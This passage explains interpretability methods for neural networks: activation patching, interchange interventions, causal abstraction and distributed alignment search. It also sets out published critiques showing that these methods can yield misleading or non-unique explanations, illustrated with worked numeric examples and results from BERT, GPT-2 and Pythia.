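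Researchers can also ablate each important component as they find it and then search again. This suits preemption, because removing the main cause reveals the backup. But McGrath and colleagues warn that importance scores from an ablated network may not describe the intact one. The backup did not produce the intact model's answer, so it should not be part of the explanation for that answer. But anyone trying to stop the behaviour needs to account for the backup, because the behaviour may continue without the main component.

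## From a component's effect to what it represents

Patching a component, alone or together with its backups, can show that it matters to the output. Many well-known findings go further. Wang and colleagues say that the S-Inhibition heads affect the choice of name and that they pass on where the repeated name first appeared. The second claim has the form "this component holds variable V of algorithm A", where an algorithm is a series of steps and its variables are the intermediate results. A large effect alone can't establish a claim of this form.

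### Making the same swap in an algorithm and a network

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. We suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of neurons, the site, holds S. An interchange intervention tests this by making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* recounts that Atticus Geiger and colleagues showed in 2021 how such swaps can test whether a network implements an algorithm. The input being processed is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the test has four steps:

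1. Run the algorithm on the source and note that S = 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set S to 9. It outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activation at the site.
4. Run the network on the base with the saved activation patched in. The network passes if it also outputs 12.

Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary activation patching. What the test adds is an exact prediction, which other hypotheses about the site may not share:

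| What the site holds | Output after the patch | Change from the original 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 0 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 3 |
| S = a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 6 |
| The final sum | 15 | 9 |

The site with the final sum has the largest effect, so a researcher looking for S by effect size would choose the wrong place.

One pair of inputs isn't enough, however. If the network adds b + c first and the site holds that sum, the patch gives 1 + 11 = 12, and the network passes the test although our hypothesis is false. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two cases, because the patch then gives 12 if the site holds a + b and 15 if it holds b + c. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

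If they agree under every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The definition uses a function τ, which translates states of the network into states of the algorithm:

τ(network's state on input x after intervention i) = algorithm's state on input τ(x) after intervention τ(i)

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene in the network and then translate, or translate first and intervene in the algorithm. This is much more demanding than matching the network's ordinary outputs, which any correct method of adding three numbers would do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the formal theory. In practice the match is rarely perfect, and researchers use its accuracy to measure how well the algorithm approximates the network.

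### The first test on language

Geiger's team tried this in 2021 on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", as in "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A simple procedure labels every pair correctly by working out how the matching words are related, then the matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. On a hard test set, BERT reached 88.5% accuracy after training on the task, and an LSTM reached only 46.3%.

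The team tested whether either network computes the procedure's intermediate results. For each result, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases, they searched dozens of places in BERT. At each place, they swapped activations between every two of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, about a million swaps in all. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the output the procedure predicted. The group had to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

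In BERT, the largest group for the object noun phrases had 383 of the 1,000 examples. The best place was in the fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. For the other intermediate results, the largest groups ranged from 5.5% to 21.4% of the examples. In the LSTM, no group exceeded 2.5%. Probes could recover the relation between the noun phrases from nearly every place the team searched, whereas swaps worked well in only a few.

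This is good evidence that BERT used something like the procedure on some examples, but it leaves the other 617 unexplained. The team also chose the group because the swaps succeeded in it, and their criterion was lenient, since it required only one swap that changes the answer. They compared the hypothesis with close alternatives, in which the intermediate result depended on slightly different words. Every alternative did worse, but some only slightly. When they added the first sentence's subject noun to the four words that should matter, the largest group still had 372 examples, so the evidence about exactly which words the site combines is weak.

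### Variables that lie along directions

These swaps replaced the network's whole vector at a position, which may hold several variables. If a site in the adding network holds both S and c, patching the whole site gives 15 instead of 12, and the test fails even though S is there. Dividing the site into neurons helps only if each variable has its own neurons.

The tiny true-or-false network from the beginning of this account shows what can go wrong. It should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1, and its equations are:

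h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

If h1 holds the first input, replacing its value on the base [0, 1] with its value on the source [1, 1] should change the answer to "true". But h1 is 0.60 on the source and h2 is 0.94 on the base, which gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false".

Yet the network does hold the first input, because 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 always equals x1. The input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which uses both neurons. To swap only what lies along a direction v of length 1, we change the base's activation vector to:

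new h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

This moves the hidden values from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The output becomes 0.08, which means "true", as predicted. The hidden layer represents the two inputs along directions rotated by 20 degrees relative to the neurons.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced, learns it:

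1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer, and a number of dimensions k for the variable to occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation vectors.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activation vectors. Copy the first k numbers of the source's rotated vector into the base's, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap. Adjust the rotation to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights alone.
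5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy.

A full rotation takes a lot of computation for long vectors, so *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the k directions that carry the variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS that also learns how many dimensions to use for the variable, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

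The first experiment used a small three-layer network that takes four objects, arranged in two pairs, and outputs "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate results: whether the first pair is equal and whether the second is. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, distributed alignment search reached an accuracy of 1.00 for this algorithm in the first layer, where guessing would give about 0.50. A search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation.

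The method could also reject a hypothesis. When the proposed variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed close to 0.50 in every layer.

Even a perfect score doesn't show how the site stores a variable. If the site in the adding network held a and b side by side without adding them, swapping the whole site would still give 12, and the swap would work for every other pair too. To check, the researchers learned a second rotation inside the dimensions already found and tried to swap the identity of one object separately. In the small network this failed, with accuracies of about 0.50, so the site seems to hold only whether the objects are equal.

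BERT gave the opposite result. The task was to judge sentence pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi", and the proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second. Distributed alignment search reached an accuracy of 1.00 in layer 9. But the second rotation could swap the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the apparent representation of the relation mostly encoded the identities of the two words.

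### A direction that works only when someone patches it

Distributed alignment search chooses directions because patching them changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can meet this condition although the network doesn't normally use it. They give an example with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives:

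h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The unit h3 carries the input to the output. The unit h1 also copies the input but is disconnected, since its weight is zero. The unit h2 is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Now process x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5:

| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
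| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching h3. Along that direction, the two runs differ only because h1 differs. But the patch spreads this difference over both h1 and h2, which sets h2 to 2, a value no input produces. This is an example of an unnatural activation opening a hidden pathway. Patching h1 and h2 completely has no effect, because h2 then keeps a value it takes on real inputs.

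Large models have room for many such directions. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on the rest of the model. A direction that combines one of these dimensions with a dormant direction can appear to represent a variable.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in the name-choice task. They used distributed alignment search to look for the information about name position that the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers. They searched at two places between these heads: the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer. Each patch came from a sentence with the first two names swapped. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value,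 so a fall above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that is connected to later steps | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "connected" means that the three Name Movers can read it when they decide where to attend.)

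In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention, which the researchers calculated separately. Random directions would have a similarity of about 0.03.

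The tests used new names, places and sentence patterns, so the false result didn't come from memorised examples. It also didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned, because when Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction among its neurons, with an even stronger effect.

They found the same thing with facts. Patching one direction in an MLP could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that a ROME edit to an MLP's weights is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction of its activations. Without the disconnected part, the equivalent interventions had rewrite scores below 0.001. An edit can activate a dormant pathway in nearly any middle layer, whether or not the fact was stored there, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could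 edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

### Whether the dormant pathway is an illusion

Zhengxuan Wu, who helped to develop distributed alignment search, and several colleagues replied in 2024. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, summarise one of their arguments, which is that an explanation found by this method still lets people predict and control the model, and is therefore useful. (Geiger is an author both of this reply and of the later, published version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues, so the dispute isn't simply between two camps.)

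The reply has some force, because the counterfactual is still true. There is also a difficulty in the three-unit example that Makelov and colleagues point out themselves. Describe the hidden layer by three new axes: h3, the direction v halfway between h1 and h2, and the direction u at right angles to both. On any input x, the contributions to the output are then:

x from h3 + x from v − x from u = x

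In this description, v carries the input to the output, and h3 and u cancel each other out. The arithmetic gives no reason to treat one set of axes as the real one, so calling v an illusion in this network is arbitrary.

In GPT-2 small the choice is less arbitrary, because the MLP and the residual stream are separate parts of the model, and redescribing the MLP's direction as the normal route would require axes that mix the two. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP contains two position signals that always cancel, since their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction. Their result with random weights supports this view, because training can't have put two balanced signals into untrained weights.

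Patching this direction shifts the model's prediction toward the other name, which may be useful to someone who wants to control the model. But the best available evidence indicates that the MLP in layer 8 does not pass the name's position to the Name Movers. People usually want an interpretability study to establish this second kind of claim, about what information a component represents.

This objection applies only to patches that replace part of a component's activation. Replacing the whole activation gives the component a value that the network produced on another input, so the patch can't mix a disconnected direction with a dormant one inside that component. Whole-component patching is therefore an easy check on a direction, although it can still create unnatural combinations between components. If a direction in a component has a large effect and the whole component has none, the direction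 needs further explanation. The residual stream is a safer place to look for directions, because everything that earlier layers have computed at a word must pass through it.

### When the map does the computing

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes a layer's activations so that some of the new numbers stand for an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty. *Any* algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of *any* network that meets five conditions:

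- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that most of these are realistic for language models, at least approximately. The adding network helps show why the theorem holds. Suppose it really adds b + c first, and we want to show that it computes S = a + b. Because the activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute S = 9 from the source's activation and c = 3 from the base's. It can then convert these values into an unused activation from which the network outputs 12. The network passes the test, but the map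 did the addition, and the later layers only turned the result into an answer.

By the theorem, such a map exists, but a researcher might still be unable to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of small reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reproduced the earlier finding that rotations work well in the first layer and poorly in the third. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. In networks with random weights, which can't do the task, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

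They also used the name-choice task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time or in reverse. The nonlinear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task, and are more worrying in practice.

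Even the nonlinear map stayed at about 50% when the proposed variable was the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's size, since the information seems to be in the activations.

### Which restrictions give the test content again

The strictest restriction allows no map and swaps only whole neurons or components. The theorem doesn't apply to such experiments, because there is no map to do the computing. But they would fail to find the first input in the true-or-false network, because no single neuron represents it.

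Allowing only rotations is a compromise, and most research makes it. The theorem doesn't apply to rotations either. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start. That suggests the linear map was measuring something about the model. It can still miss information that the network encodes in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such encodings. (A variable that needs more than one dimension isn't necessarily a problem. The months on a circle lie in a plane, and a rotation can swap the whole plane.)

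Linearity doesn't guarantee a meaningful result, though. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports that, on random networks, distributed alignment search could do no better than chance with a small hidden layer, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input. Large language models have wide layers, so a researcher should run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search scores as well on that copy, the original result isn't evidence of what training produced.

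Testing on new material also helps detect a map that has merely memorised which activation leads to which name. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored poorly on sentences with another set. A map that had found a general position signal should still work on the new names. But this test does not rule out a direction that opens a dormant pathway, because the misleading MLP direction found by Makelov and colleagues did carry over to new names.

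Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a general rule for how complex a map may be. They recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and comparing accuracy against complexity elsewhere. The same question arose in an earlier debate about probes, because a complex probe can also learn to compute a property that the network doesn't, and that debate never settled it. Choosing a map means assuming something about how the network stores information, and high accuracy with that map can't by itself confirm the assumption.

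### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Another objection applies even when nobody learns a map. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check nearly every possible explanation of it. They tried the two usual strategies, starting from a circuit and starting from an algorithm.

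They first searched for circuits by removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. Both interpretations fit every activation, but they lead to different accounts of the layers that follow.

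Starting from algorithms, they listed 56 ways of writing XOR with simple gates and tested two: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For each, they looked for groups of neurons that held the intermediate results, and they accepted only those with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such groups, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches found from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

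The figure of 45,543 overstates the problem. Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap, since adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit often gives another perfect circuit, and Wang and colleagues' minimality test would discard the larger one. The labels also had to fit the neurons' activations but weren't tested with swaps. The 159 matches are better evidence because they passed the interchange test. XOR makes that test easy to pass, however, because its four input combinations allow few different swaps that could expose a wrong hypothesis. This may be why training on more gates left fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in large language models but argue that someone would have to show this.

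This objection applies directly to studies of whole components, unlike the other two, because the circuits and matches consisted of ordinary neurons. It concerns the inference from a list of important parts to the one algorithm they are supposed to carry out, not the finding that a given neuron matters. Patching one site at a time is especially unlikely to settle which algorithm that is.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

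Méloux and colleagues consider two answers. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable as long as each lets people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The other answer is to apply stricter tests, for those who find the pragmatic view unsatisfying because they want to know what the network is *really* doing. Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to be enough, since simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments.

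The pragmatic view works best when the rival explanations give the same predictions for everything one might want to do with the network. Two explanations of the XOR network can give the same predictions for all four inputs and every swap tried so far, but different predictions for what would happen if an engineer deleted a particular neuron. In that case uniqueness matters, but deleting the neuron would test which prediction is right.

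Joshi and colleagues offer a more modest standard. A set of experiments narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a group of explanations that those experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A researcher can safely claim whatever is true of every explanation in the class, and needs a new kind of intervention to claim more.

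In the adding network, swapping the whole site has the same effect whether the site holds the sum a + b or holds a and b separately. In either case, the researcher can say that later steps get a + b from this site. To say that the network has already added the two numbers, the researcher must also try to swap a without b, and fail.
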